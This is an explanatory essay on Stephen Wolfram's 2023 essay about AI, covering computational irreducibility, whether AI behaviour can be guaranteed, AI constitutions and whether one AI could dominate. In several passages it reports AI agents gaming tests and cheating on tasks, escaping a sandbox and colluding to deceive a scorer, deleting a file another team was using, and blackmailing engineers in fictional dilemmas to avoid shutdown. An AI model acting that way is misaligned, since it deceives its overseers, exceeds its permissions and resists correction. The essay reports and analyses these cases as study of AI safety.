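# Stephen Wolfram's 2023 Essay "Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?"

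## The essay and the idea it rests on

Stephen Wolfram published the long essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* on his website on 15 March 2023. Wolfram is a physicist by training. For more than 35 years he has run Wolfram Research, the software company that makes Mathematica, the Wolfram Language and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha. Since the early 1980s he has also studied what very simple programs do when run, and most of what he says about AI comes from that work.

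Wolfram wrote the essay in response to ChatGPT, which was then about four months old. A program could suddenly write a passable essay, and he wanted to work out how far this would go and where it would leave people. He presented the essay as a snapshot of his thinking, necessarily incomplete. It has ten parts and an afterword. The opening parts cover ChatGPT and the theory of simple programs. Wolfram then asks what AIs will never be able to do, whether people will run out of work, what economic progress consists of, and how anyone can tell an AI what to do. In the remaining parts, he considers what a world run by AIs would be like, who would govern it, whether it will end badly, and how to prepare. The afterword covers historical data on American jobs and how Americans spend their time.

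Wolfram Media, the publishing arm of Wolfram's company, has since published the essay as an ebook with a 2026 copyright date. The publisher's page, Wolfram (2026), lists a price of $3.99 and a publication date of summer 2026. The company's main website, Wolfram, still marked the title "Coming Soon" in September, but the ebook shop Kobo was already selling it in August, and Jansen's post on the company's forum, *New Stephen Wolfram Writings ePub Series*, counted it among the books already out. The ebook's text is very probably the same as the essay's, because the company's blog, Wolfram (2026), describes the series as a conversion of existing posts, the ebook's contents list matches the essay's headings one for one, and none of the listings mentions a revision. Wolfram's later thinking appears in his newer essays, especially one on software bugs from July 2026.

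### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is about the simplest device that counts as a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold a symbol, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a handful of internal states. A fixed table lists, for every combination of state and symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. Alan Turing introduced the model in 1936. Given enough tape and time, some Turing machine can calculate anything a modern computer can.

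A Turing machine needs only two states, "carry" and "return", to add one to a binary number. The head starts on the last digit, and the blank tape to the left of the number counts as 0s. In "carry", the machine changes a 1 to a 0 and steps left, or changes a 0 to a 1, steps right and switches to "return". In "return", it changes nothing and keeps stepping right until it leaves the number, where it stops. For example, 5 is 101 in binary. The machine changes the last 1 to 0 and the 0 beside it to 1, then moves right past the end of the number, leaving 110, which is 6.

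Turing proved two things about such machines that matter here. First, a single universal machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that other machine, which is why one laptop can run any software. Second, no general method solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H could always determine this correctly, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it gets its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

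The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. Many programs are still easy to judge, but some are hard even though they are tiny. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), Wolfram follows a short expression in combinators, a minimal programming notation. It shows no sign of finishing after 100,000 steps, but it does finish after 137,356,329.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

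Everything so far has been proved. Wolfram adds a claim about how common this sort of behaviour is. His 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, calls it the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is a computation, and that all these computations, including those of a brain, a laptop and the weather, are equally sophisticated. In the book's online text at Wolfram Science, the principle has a weaker and a stronger part. The weaker part is that there is an upper limit on how sophisticated any computation can be, which many computer scientists would accept. The stronger part is that nearly everything not obviously simple reaches that limit, which Wolfram presents as his belief.

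His best evidence comes from very small systems that are universal. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, in which every cell's next colour depends on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules of this kind, one, rule 110, has been proved universal. Alex Smith later proved the same of a Turing machine with two states and three colours, winning a prize Wolfram had offered. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents Smith's proof as new evidence for the principle. Wolfram's *What Is Ruliology?* (2026) cites both results in a similar way.

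This evidence is limited. A universal system can run any program when given exactly the right input, but the principle requires such systems to use their full computing power in ordinary cases. Wolfram conceded in the book that proving a wide range of systems universal would not establish the principle. Scientific American's *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000* called it a conjecture, which seems the right word. Wolfram has himself named ways it could be false. Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Wolfram* (2003), a set of notes on one of his talks, records his remark that rule 30, another of the 256 automata, might not be universal. The critical essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* adds that the principle is expressed only in words, not in a formula. Its author acknowledges that the same is true of the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that Turing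 machines can do anything we would call mechanical calculation.

### Irreducibility, and the pockets in it

Wolfram derives computational irreducibility from the Principle of Computational Equivalence, and most of the 2023 essay depends on it. A forecaster needs a shortcut to predict what a system will do before it does it. Wolfram reasons that if the forecaster's brain and computers are no more sophisticated than the system, there will in general be no shortcut, and the only way to learn the outcome is to go through the same steps.

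The inference is weaker than it sounds, because equally sophisticated systems can differ in speed. One universal computer may use a much better method than another to solve the same problem. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns did prove in 1965 that some computations allow no great shortcut. They showed that computers given more running time can solve problems that no program can solve in substantially less. But no one has proved that the particular systems Wolfram has in mind are of this kind.

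Wolfram's favourite example, rule 30, shows how large the gap is. When the rule starts from a single black cell, the column of colours below that cell looks like a record of coin tosses. In 2019 Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether it ever begins to repeat. It does not in the first billion steps, and nobody knew whether it does later. Another, as Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* reports, is whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. Running the rule in the obvious way takes on the order of n² cell updates, so he was offering $10,000 even for proof of a lower bound far below that. In October 2026 Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a personal project site, still described the question about repetition as unproved. Wolfram, in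 *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026), grants that whether a faster program exists has been "fiendishly difficult" to answer except in special cases. For most systems, then, irreducibility is strongly suspected because people have long tried and failed to find shortcuts.

Even an irreducible process always has some features that one can predict or prove without running it in full. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. Rule 73, for instance, grows a complicated pattern from one black cell, but the black cells in it only ever come in blocks of odd length. Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many such pockets, and that scientific and technological progress consists largely of finding them. But the pockets may not include the property somebody cares about in a program, such as never deleting the wrong file, and much of the dispute over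 the essay is about whether they do.

### Machines that almost add one

*Towards a Theory of Bugs* illustrates these ideas most clearly, because its programs are small enough to examine completely. Wolfram studied Turing machines with three states and two colours. Each machine has six combinations of state and colour, with twelve possible instructions for each combination, so there are 12⁶, or about three million, machines. He searched them for ones that compute n + 1, and found one that gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 6 but returns 9 instead of 8 for an input of 7.

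In binary, 7 is 111 and the right answer is 1000. The head sweeps left and carries, as it should. On the way back, when it ought to leave the tape alone, it makes some extra moves and writes a wrong digit, so that the tape ends up holding 1001. The same thing goes wrong at 15, 23, 31 and every other number whose binary form ends in 111. Other machines hold out for longer:

| Machine | Right for inputs | First wrong input | Correct answer | Machine's answer |
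|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 0 to 6 | 7 (111) | 8 (1000) | 9 (1001) |
| 3 states | 0 to 14 | 15 (1111) | 16 (10000) | 20 (10100) |
| 4 states | 0 to 62 | 63 (111111) | 64 (1000000) | 72 (1001000) |

A tester who tried the first sixty inputs on the four-state machine would have concluded that it worked. The latest input at which any machine first fails is 3 for two-state machines, 15 for three-state machines and 63 for four-state machines. These figures fit the formula 2^(2(s−1)) − 1 for s states, which would give 255 for five states, but extrapolating from three cases is the habit Wolfram warns against. Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Ruliology* gives Wolfram's term for inferring from finitely many runs of a program that it will always behave the same way, "ruliological induction". Wolfram also shows worse failures. One machine works normally until input 42 and then spreads along the tape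 without limit. Another enters an endless loop at input 151.

The same essay also shows that some machines can be proved correct for every input. Of the three-state machines, 8,934 compute n + 1 correctly for every input, as do more than nine million of the roughly four billion four-state machines. Seventeen two-state machines do so too, and Wolfram gives complete proofs for these by mathematical induction. The two-state machine described earlier shows how such a proof can work. Counting the blank tape as 0s, every number ends in a 0 followed by some number m of 1s, and adding one turns that ending into a 1 followed by m 0s. If m is zero, the head is on a 0, writes a 1 and leaves, which is correct. Suppose the machine is correct for m 1s, and give it m + 1 of them. It turns the last 1 into a 0 and steps left, which puts it at the right end of a 0 followed by m 1s, the case it handles correctly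 by assumption. Then it steps right, passes over the 0 it wrote at the start, and stops. So it is also correct for m + 1, and therefore for every number.

Wolfram used software to find proofs for all three classes into which the 17 machines fall, and he reports that the proofs for correct three-state machines are manageable. For larger machines he expects proofs of unlimited length. Some systems that look complicated can still be proved correct, however. He shows a cellular automaton that doubles the length of a block of cells through a pattern that looks random inside. He proves that it never fails by showing that the pattern's edge never moves outward and that the interior cannot die out before the edge has consumed it. He tested a similar-looking automaton on inputs up to 100,000 and found no failures, but he has no proof that it always works.

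The n + 1 machines are better evidence about testing than about irreducibility. The failures of the machine that fails at 7 follow a simple rule, and anyone who knows the rule can predict them. Since no three-state machine fails for the first time after 15, sixteen runs are enough to show whether any given one is correct. Wolfram also makes a much stronger claim, that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program's doing anything computationally significant. His examples don't establish this. One can prove that a sorting program always puts its list in order without knowing what any particular sorted list will look like.

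### What Wolfram concludes about AI

The 2023 essay applies all this to AI in three main claims, which have rather different kinds of support.

- Nobody can guarantee how a powerful AI will behave, even if its makers give it an agreed set of principles, which Wolfram calls an AI constitution. The support is a mathematical argument: theorems such as Turing's, joined to the thesis that AI systems which make full use of computation are irreducible.
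- No single "apex intelligence" will end up dominating everything else. Wolfram argues here from theory and analogy, starting from the fact that for any limit on running time some Turing machine runs longer and still halts, and carrying it over to competition among AIs.
- People will still have things to do. This rests partly on irreducibility, which Wolfram expects to keep throwing up new problems and choices, and partly on Census records of American occupations since 1850.

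## Can AI behaviour be predicted or guaranteed?

Suppose someone wants an AI that will never do anything bad. The obvious plan is to write rules against the bad things, test the system, and look inside it if doubts remain. Wolfram holds that none of this can give certainty. His argument has three steps:

1. An AI that uses the full power of computation is irreducible. Even a simple AI is hard to predict if its surroundings are irreducible.
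2. No rule or test can therefore guarantee that it never does anything bad. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, and nobody will know how an AI handles an unprecedented earthquake until one happens. Nor can anyone prove that it will never do something "crazy", on any definition of the word worth having.
3. The only systematic way to rule out surprises is to build a system that is not irreducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

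In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm (#148)*, Wolfram added that reading an AI's code gives no assurance either, for the same reason. He doesn't think people are any more predictable. History is full of leaders who did crazy things, and in his view we trust them a little more than AIs only because they would suffer from their mistakes along with us.

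The second step is the weak one, because a guarantee concerns only one thing that a system will or won't do, and that one thing may lie in a pocket of reducibility. The essay's own example of a pocket, that the leftmost cell of some pattern will always be black, has the same form as a safety guarantee. Wolfram would have to show that the properties people care about in an AI lie outside the pockets to reach his conclusion. He asserts this for any "realistically nontrivial" property but doesn't prove it.

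### Every program and one program

Wolfram's claim is close to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that concerns what a program computes, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is giving the right answer for every input.

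The same reasoning applies to safety. A checker that could tell, for any program, whether it ever performs some forbidden action could also solve the halting problem. Given a program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its access to the forbidden action switched off, and then performs the action. The new program performs the action if and only if P halts, so the checker would reveal whether P halts. No program can do this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

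Alfonseca and colleagues built on this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, and concluded that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent machine. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and specialists in formal verification have proved an operating system correct.

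Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assumed that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its operation, so guaranteeing its behaviour would mean guaranteeing the behaviour of every program. CSER replied that one could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

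The reply is logically correct, and Wolfram's own proofs about machines that add one support it. But it applies less well to today's AI, because developers train a large model instead of writing it line by line with a proof in mind, and nobody has a specification to check it against. Developers also haven't avoided running arbitrary programs, since AI agents now routinely write and execute code. Wolfram noticed the problem early. He told Walker that he had been about to let ChatGPT run whatever code it wrote on his computer, then realised this was probably a bad idea. But if he barred it from changing any file, it would lose much of its usefulness.

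His file example suggests a milder remedy than step three, which is to restrict a program's access while leaving its computing power intact. A program without permission to write to a disk cannot delete anything on it, however irreducible its calculations are. This guarantee holds only as long as the restriction does. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. CSER had conceded that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and called their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

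### Shallow and deep computation

One passage in the 2023 essay makes its main argument hard to apply to ChatGPT. Wolfram explained that in most neural networks, data "ripples once through" a fixed number of layers, while a Turing machine can return to the same data repeatedly. A computation that cannot do this is shallow and cannot be irreducible. ChatGPT does feed the text it has written back into itself. Wolfram suspected that this made it universal in a formal sense, because it could write out the successive states of a Turing machine's tape. In practice, though, he thought almost all its computation was "quite shallow".

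If so, irreducibility hardly applied to ChatGPT, the program that had prompted the essay. Still, nobody could guarantee what ChatGPT would say. Running a network quickly shows what it does with one input, but a guarantee has to cover all inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts only ten pieces long. The network also follows a rule that training produced and nobody chose. These are good reasons to doubt guarantees, and they apply to shallow systems too.

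In a later essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested how well a neural network could predict the evolution of a cellular automaton. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples, then gave it the first half of a pattern and asked for the rest. It got the simple parts basically right but the complicated parts only roughly right, as one would expect of a system that has to predict the outcome of a long process in one go.

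Since the essay was published, models have begun to reason in writing before they answer. Each new token (a word or part of a word) depends on everything before it. Writing ten thousand tokens of reasoning takes ten thousand passes through the network, one after another, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text. An agent that can run code has no fixed limit on depth.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. No one has proved whether such work is irreducible in Wolfram's strict sense, but the same is true of nearly everything. Still, "shallow" no longer describes such work, and his argument fits the AI of 2026 much better than the AI he wrote about in 2023.

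The same proof also counts against step three. Nobody could have predicted what the agents would try, but a small, well-understood program checks the finished proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows. This guarantees the result without restricting the AI's power or predicting its behaviour, because the guarantee applies to the finished proof. The method requires someone to state exactly what counts as success. Mathematicians can do that for a theorem, and programmers for some software, but nobody can yet do it for "acted in the user's interest".

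### Guarantees and failure rates

Perhaps safety doesn't need a guarantee. People board airliners without proof that they will arrive, because crashes are rare. A commenter in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the Walker interview, similarly observed that countless variables affect everything in engineering and social science too, yet people still estimate the expected value of the alternatives. The weather, Wolfram's favourite comparison for AI, illustrates this. Forecasters can't say where each cloud will be next Tuesday, but when good ones put the chance of rain at 70%, it rains about 70% of the time.

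Testing has difficulty establishing that a failure is very rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, in situations like those the system will meet in use. That is manageable for typing errors, but testing alone will hardly ever be enough for a failure that nobody could undo, so Wolfram's worry still largely applies to such failures.

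Researchers now have figures for ordinary misbehaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating means meeting the scoring criteria without properly doing the job, or doing something off-limits in the process. Faisal reports that in one scenario an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

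| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Faisal |
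| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Faisal |

No model reached zero, as Wolfram would expect. But the worst rate is nearly eighty times the best, and irreducibility can't explain that gap, since it would apply to all of these systems alike. Most of the difference comes from something about how developers build and train their models. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models could easily change, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large for that margin to explain. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with some caution. The rates don't measure how often the same models cheat in daily use, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of what people ask agents to do.

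Other evaluators have found the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had catalogued 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something.

Strict instructions not to cheat reduced models' cheating by about three-quarters in one study. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of cases, often by looking up published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. Eight models still passed some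 exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Those that kept cheating searched the web less and probed the test's infrastructure more. These side effects are about as close as the measurements come to Wolfram's picture of rules with unforeseen consequences.

### An AI constitution

Wolfram expects people to govern AIs with an AI constitution, ideally written in computational language, with examples and neural networks used to define the vaguer terms. He sees a problem even before drafting begins, because people want different things. One policy might be very good for 99% of people and very bad for 1%, while another is fairly good for 60% and fairly bad for 40%, and no theory determines which to choose. Asking AIs to copy what people do would be unpopular, because people disapprove of much human behaviour. Asking them to follow people's aspirations would not resolve the disagreement,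 because those differ too.

Walker suggested to Wolfram that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed, but his reasons had little to do with irreducibility. He said that cultures differ in their aspirations and that ethics doesn't divide into parts one can study separately. Someone choosing between killing three giraffes and killing eighteen llamas, he said, would end up considering religious beliefs about giraffes and the trade in llama wool. He suggested a menu of a couple of hundred principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", from which people could choose, though he could already imagine people protesting against individual principles a few years later.

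One LessWrong commenter agreed with Wolfram's diagnosis but objected that his remedy, a menu of principles, seemed to contradict his earlier claim that no set of principles could be enough. However, Wolfram offered the menu as a way to make choices explicit, not as a complete safeguard. Another commenter found his remarks sensible but thought they covered only half the problem, leaving out how to get an AI to follow the principles people choose. That objection is harder to answer, because Wolfram explains at length why compliance can't be guaranteed but says almost nothing about what makes it more or less likely.

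Wolfram also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any constitution for AIs will be incomplete. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Some statement in the language of such a system can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. Adding that statement as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has another such statement. Wolfram treats ethical principles as axioms and concludes that any given set will leave some ethical questions unanswered, and that no finite number of patches will fix this.

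The conclusion is surely true, but it doesn't require Gödel's theorem. "Do no harm" leaves questions open because "harm" is vague, and lawyers knew about such gaps long before Gödel published the theorem in 1931. The theorem also doesn't apply to every set of axioms. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary geometry has a complete set. And a gap in the principles need not lead to a bad action, because an AI that finds no answer in its constitution can stop and ask someone.

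When a human law produces an absurd result, courts and legislatures fix it. Wolfram's most interesting worry is that there would be no room for such fixes if AIs ran everything by themselves. He argues that an AI that treated its constitution as a set of axioms could not recognize a bad outcome as a bug, because the outcome would follow from the rules. If the constitution could revise itself, nobody could predict whether the revisions would be right.

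The documents that AI companies have since written look rather different. Claude's constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*, is a 20,000-word text in ordinary language that Anthropic uses in training. A model trained on such a text doesn't deduce its actions from axioms, and it can notice when following a rule to the letter would defeat the rule's purpose. Companies also patch these documents. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its own, the Model Spec, around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. OpenAI thus seems to share Wolfram's view that a list of rules will never cover every case, and has responded by relying less on the list. None of this answers his worry about a world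 in which AIs act entirely alone, because people at OpenAI made the revision, but it does show that people would have to choose such a world or drift into it.

### What training carries over

Experiments can test whether a trained model will follow its constitution in a situation that nobody foresaw. Wolfram predicted that an AI given examples of good behaviour would extrapolate from them in ways we can't predict. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained one of these models on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to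 about 3%.

More surprisingly, the model also improved when trained on conversations that hardly resembled the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on a small set of these conversations produced test results as good as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times the size, and better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which version of such a document they were trained on first.

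These regularities in how very complicated systems respond to training would count as what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training, even tools that were no use for the task, substantially reduced the misbehaviour.

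However, researchers find such regularities by trial and error and can't yet predict how widely a given one will hold. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is close to what Wolfram predicted about learning from examples, but the cause may simply be that nobody yet understands what training does to a network.

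## Will one AI dominate, and will it end badly?

Wolfram expects a world with millions of AIs. Nobody can be sure what even one AI will do, so such a world should be harder still to predict. He thinks AIs will take over many decisions, including those involved in running a central bank or waging a war, because they are cheaper, do better in tests, or can keep up with events that move too fast for people. In time, he expects a "civilization of AIs" that works in ways people mostly can't follow.

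Wolfram finds this less alarming than it sounds because people already live with the weather, which is also a huge computation that nobody controls or can predict in detail. He expects AI to produce its own equivalents of hurricanes and ice ages. He thinks the best people can do is arrange their civilization so that such events "don't fundamentally matter" to it.

### How far AIs resemble nature

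Wolfram acknowledges a weakness in comparing AIs to nature. Our ancestors had billions of years to adapt to nature, and our senses and habits pick out what is predictable in it, but we have had no such time with AIs. He also grants that nature, asteroid impacts aside, seems close enough to equilibrium that it probably won't wipe us out, and that AIs may be different because they are new.

Comparing AI to the weather has another weakness, which Wolfram doesn't discuss. The weather doesn't adapt to people's precautions, but an AI agent with a task may respond to an obstacle by looking for a way around it, as the OpenAI agents did when they escaped from their sandbox in July 2026. Bacteria are a closer and much less comforting comparison, because they evolve resistance to antibiotics.

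The comparison is too gloomy in one respect. Unlike the weather, AIs could be shut down, because they run in data centres that people own. Wolfram thinks shutting them down may get harder. He imagines a bot with no identifiable owner that makes friends on social media and pays its running costs from donations and advertising. Deleting it would hurt its friends, even if the bot itself felt no pain.

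### The argument against an apex intelligence

Many people who worry about AI fear that one system will keep improving itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, until it dominates everything else. Wolfram calls such a system an apex intelligence and thinks computational irreducibility rules it out. He argues that for any achievement one specifies, some possible program exceeds it, so no program can be best at everything. He takes this argument from metabiology, a field started by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that models evolution with mutating programs. Wolfram concludes that there will inevitably be an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner. By the same reasoning, he argues, evolution can never produce an ultimate organism.

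Wolfram's example is the time a Turing machine runs before it halts, which can exceed any limit. If the limit is a million steps, a machine with a million and one states can exceed it by moving right once in each state and then halting. The example doesn't depend on irreducibility, only on the fact that one can always build a bigger machine.

The conclusion reverses if all the machines have to be the same size. Only finitely many machines have a given number of states and symbols, so there must be a longest run among those that halt when started on a blank tape. With two symbols, the record is 6 steps for two states, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989, and in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines beats it.

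No program can work out the record number of steps for every size of machine, because such a program would solve the halting problem. It could run any machine for the record number of steps for its size, and if the machine hadn't stopped by then, it never would. So although each size has a winner, nobody can draw up a complete list of them.

Real AIs are more like the machines of one size. Only so many exist at any moment, running on a limited supply of chips and electricity, and one of them may well be the strongest. A better program can't compete with it until somebody builds that program, and a dominant AI might prevent that. Wolfram considers a similar worry that evolution could get stuck before finding a better organism. He replies that organisms can change in so many directions that there is typically a way forward, "at least given enough time", but a dominant AI might not give its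 rivals that time.

Some achievements also cannot be exceeded. No program can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, and no machine can add 1 to a number more reliably than the machines Wolfram has proved correct for every number.

An AI doesn't need to be best at everything to overpower people. Humans drove passenger pigeons to extinction even though the pigeons were better at flying. There were once billions of them in North America, but people shot them and cut down their forests, and the last one died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

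### What happens when small programs compete

Wolfram has since studied competition directly in *Games between Programs* (June 2026), playing large numbers of very small programs against each other. The main game was matching pennies, in which both players choose one of two moves each round. The first player gains a point and the second loses one if the moves match, and the scoring is reversed if they differ.

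Most of the players were finite state machines, which have a few internal states, each with an assigned move. The opponent's last move determines which state the machine enters next. There are 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three. Wolfram also evolved a ten-state machine by making random changes and keeping those that didn't lower its score. An average score of 1 means winning every round in the long run, and 0 means breaking even.

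| Player | Opponents | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.151 |
| Best three-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.593 |
| Evolved ten-state machine | All two-state machines | 1 |
| Same ten-state machine | All three-state machines | 0.603 |

The ten-state machine wins because it is large enough to have different parts for different opponents. It still loses to some three-state machines because none of its parts can deal with them. This fits Wolfram's claim that no program is best against everything. But the machine beats every one of its two-state opponents, and an AI that could do the same to people would be dangerous even if other AIs could beat it.

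When Wolfram let two four-state machines evolve against each other, the lead kept changing hands, much as one would expect in an ecosystem. It changed hands less often with larger machines. These games are only limited evidence about whether one AI would dominate, since neither player can seize the other's resources or stop it from playing.

Wolfram also asked whether complicated strategies win. He found no strong connection between winning and complexity among finite state machines, and the highest-scoring cellular automata tended to behave rather simply.

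He also tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The best two-state machine cooperates until its opponent first betrays it, then never cooperates again. The more forgiving "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move and won a famous tournament of programs submitted by people, ranked quite low. This may be because Wolfram's machines faced every possible two-state strategy, including many that nobody would submit.

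Wolfram concludes that there is usually no way to prove in advance which strategy is best, so the competition has to be run to find out. This is easy for finite state machines. A ten-state machine and a three-state machine have only 30 combinations of states, so their play starts repeating within 30 rounds. Some of his cellular automata are much harder to judge, and one pair had no clear winner after 500 rounds.

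### Before the ecosystem arrives

Wolfram's optimism about an ecosystem of AIs applies only to the long run. He writes that the ecosystem may not come about in the shorter term, and that the present tendency to centralise AI could make its behaviour less stable than it would be among many competing systems. He also thinks AIs that learn from people may inherit a "drive to win" from our evolutionary history, "perhaps also against us". An AI constitution might restrain this drive until the AIs reach an equilibrium of their own. He is therefore only partly sceptical of doom. He argues against one AI ruling for ever, but this doesn't rule out a catastrophe that kills everyone first, in which case the later equilibrium would hardly matter to us.

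Wolfram gave a more practical argument in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, a 2024 interview for the magazine Reason. Mangu-Ward asked him whether competition among AIs might restrain them, and he answered that a "society of AIs" is more stable than one AI that rules all the others. He said there were already many language models because once people knew that ChatGPT was possible, building another was not so difficult, and companies and countries were willing to pay for it.

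This is better evidence than the Turing machines, and so far events have supported his view. For example, Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates in December 2026 covered models from four competing companies. But rivals can keep up only while they can copy or rediscover the leader's methods faster than the leader finds new ones. An AI that rapidly improved itself might be the first leader they couldn't keep up with.

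Even a lasting ecosystem of AIs might not be safe for people. An equilibrium in nature doesn't protect any particular species, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. Wolfram suggests that people may come to see AIs as like the Olympian gods, fighting among themselves and sometimes affecting mortals, but in Greek mythology those effects were often harmful.

Rival AIs might keep each other in check, for instance by reporting each other's misconduct. They might also cooperate against the people supervising them, as the OpenAI agents did when they worked together to look for ways to deceive the scorer of their test. Having many AIs helps only if enough of them are on our side, so alignment remains a problem.

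### Whether machines want things

In November 2024 Wolfram discussed these questions for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published the conversation as *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). Yudkowsky objects even to the phrase "AI risk", arguing that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth (MIRI, 2025).

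Much of the early discussion was about what it means for a machine to "want" something. The LessWrong post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes Wolfram as stuck for a long time on whether the word wrongly treats machines as people. Eventually the two began to talk more abstractly about systems that steer towards goals. According to MLST's summary, Wolfram still doubted that AI would necessarily develop the kind of goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears.

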